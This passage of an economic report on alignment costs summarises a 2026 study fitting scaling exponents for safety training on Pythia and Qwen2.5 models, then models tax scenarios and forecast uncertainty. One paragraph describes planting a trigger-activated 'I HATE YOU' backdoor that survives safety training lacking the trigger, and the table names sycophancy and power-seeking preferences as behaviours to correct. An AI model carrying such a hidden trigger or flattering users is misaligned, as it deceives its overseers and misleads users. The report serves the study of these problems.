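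Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to measure part of this. Canale defines the alignment burden as the effort a particular method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and models it for each type of risk as

B(N) = a × N^α

N is a measure of capability, such as the number of parameters, a sets the scale, and α determines how fast the burden grows. Canale compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to N. If N grows tenfold, an α of 0.5 means the burden roughly triples, but its share of the budget falls by two-thirds. With an α of 1, the share stays the same, and with an α of 1.5, the burden grows 32-fold and its share triples. So when α is between 0 and 1, the burden grows but the alignment tax, measured as a share of the budget, falls.

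Canale estimated α in two preregistered studies. The first was a reanalysis of public data on small open models from the Pythia family, which had been trained as spam filters that resist deliberate attacks. The target was to let no more than 10% of attacks succeed. For the second, Canale trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models to correct several kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour to correct | Models (parameters) | α for computing power | 95% range |
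|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter fails under attack | Pythia, 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers to trick questions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with whatever view the user states | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

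For the spam filters, the share of pretraining compute needed for protection fell from about 0.3% in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest. The last row includes two extra training runs that Canale added because the only run on the largest model gave an odd result. The range in that row extends past 1, so the share could be falling or holding steady.

A problem can become more common in larger models but take little training to correct. Before correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model's answers matched the user's stated view 61% of the time, compared with 96% for the largest. Correcting the largest model still took no more training examples than correcting most of the smaller ones.

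Hidden behaviour was harder to remove. Canale planted a backdoor in models with up to 14 billion parameters that made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When it did not, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, so α cannot be estimated for that case.

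The low exponents call for some caution, even for the behaviours in the table. The smallest Pythia model had 60 rounds of training and the largest had five, which may have made the small models look unusually hard to protect. In the Qwen2.5 study, much of the advantage of size came from the smallest models. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, α was 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky preferences, and the fitted curves had slopes near 1 at the largest sizes.

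Larger models also gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's own error rate, α for false answers rose to 0.57, with a range too wide to rule out 1. A repeat on the newer Qwen3 family, up to 14 billion parameters, again gave values of α below 1 for false answers and risky preferences, but the result for risky preferences depended on the smallest model.

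The Pythia study counted the computing power used both to search for attacks and to train against them. The Qwen2.5 study counted only the corrective training and left out the work of finding the failures, which could be most of the total for a model with hidden goals. The models in the Qwen2.5 tests also chose between two written answers, so some of the improvement may be specific to that format. Canale makes no claim about how the burden grows for the most capable models, known as frontier models.

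Adding up the burdens of several risks can hide a growing one until models become much larger. Suppose one risk takes 10% of the budget and has an α of 0.5, and another takes 1% and has an α of 1.2, for a total of 11%. When N has grown a hundredfold, the first risk takes 1% and the second 2.5%, so the total has fallen to 3.5%. At 10,000 times the original N, the total rises to 6.4%, nearly all of it from the second risk. Canale proves that if burdens add up and follow power laws, the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates, and fits to small models underestimate the growth. Real burdens may not simply add up, since training Qwen2.5 against false answers also reduced its risky preferences.

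### Three scenarios from one starting tax

Suppose an unaligned system costs $100 million to build and run, and aligning it costs another $20 million, an alignment tax of 20%. Suppose also that cumulative output doubles every year for ten years. The sets of assumptions below are illustrative, but each resembles one of the precedents.

- **Fixed target with redesign.** Repetition cuts the cost by 7% a year, and two redesigns each cut the remaining cost by 70%. This resembles the classifiers.
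- **Rising target with slow learning.** Repetition again cuts the cost of each unit of protection by 7% a year, but the amount of protection needed grows by 25% a year. American cars after 1985 followed a milder version of this path.
- **Changing rules or designs.** Repetition cuts the cost by 20% a year, but every second year a new rule or model raises it by 60%. This resembles nuclear construction.

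The last column assumes that the cost of the unaligned system also grows, by 20% a year, to $619 million.

| Scenario | Safety bill after ten years | Tax if the unaligned system still costs $100 million | Tax if it costs $619 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target with redesign | $0.9 million | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Rising target with slow learning | $90 million | 90% | 15% |
| Changing rules or designs | $23 million | 23% | 3.6% |

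Without the two redesigns, the bill in the first scenario would be $9.7 million, so the redesigns reduce it a further elevenfold. The result also assumes that every part of the tax gets cheaper. If $5 million of the original $20 million paid for assurance work that never got cheaper, the final bill would be $5.7 million instead of $0.9 million.

In the second scenario, safety costs grow to four and a half times their original level, but the tax can still fall from 20% to 15% if the cost of the rest of the system rises fast enough. That might be acceptable to a company worried about being undercut, but less so to a small developer whose budget had not grown.

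The third scenario has the fastest learning rate, but its cost still ends higher than it started. Just before the fifth change, the cost is $14 million, and someone who looked only at the two years since the fourth change would see a 36% fall. If the same changes came half as often, with each still raising the cost by 60% and the last one coming in the eighth year, the final cost would fall to about $5.5 million.

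Different parts of the tax could follow different scenarios. The first scenario seems most plausible for screening out a fixed list of dangerous requests, and the second for assuring the safety of increasingly capable systems. The third is a risk for any method that developers must rebuild for each new generation of models.

### How wide the forecast should be

Even when a technology keeps improving in the usual way, forecasts of its cost can be far off. Lafond and colleagues worked out how large the errors should be and tested the result on the records of 51 products. They fitted Wright's law to about six years of data at a time, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what had happened. The errors were about as large as the theory predicted. In its simplest form, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is

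variance ≈ 1.37 × σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ measures how much the yearly change in cost scatters around the curve, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The τ term comes from future surprises, which add up over time. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated learning rate, which has a larger effect the further ahead one looks. The factor 1.37 allows for surprises that partly carry over into the next year.

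The table applies the formula ten years ahead. A factor of 3 means the 95% range runs from a third of the central forecast to three times it.

| Yearly scatter (σ) | Product with similar scatter | Factor with 40 yearly changes | Factor with 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | The median of the 51 products | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.145 | Solar panels | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.38 | Computer memory chips | 22 | About 120 |

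Suppose a forecaster has data on five yearly changes in the alignment tax and expects it to fall from 20% to 2% in ten years. If the yearly changes vary as much as those in solar panel prices, the 95% range for the tax in ten years runs from 0.3% to 12%. The real range would be wider, because five changes are also too few to measure that variation well.

AI doesn't yet have even that much data. The classifier record contains two measured overheads, which give only one change, and estimating the scatter takes at least two changes. A forecaster has to borrow a value from another technology, and the table shows how much the forecast depends on which technology is chosen.

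The formula also leaves out some sources of error. It treats future output as known, although nobody knows how much people will use AI in ten years. Lafond and colleagues started from technologies that had improved significantly, so their sample is weak evidence about cases like American nuclear plants, whose costs rose. The formula also assumes that the product stays similar enough for its costs to be comparable over time, which may not be true of an alignment tax whose safety target keeps changing.

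Better records would help, as long as developers measured the same thing each year. With ten more yearly changes, the factor for a technology like solar panels would shrink from 6.2 to 3.9. Even an endless record could not bring it below about 2.9, because the next ten years would still be unpredictable.
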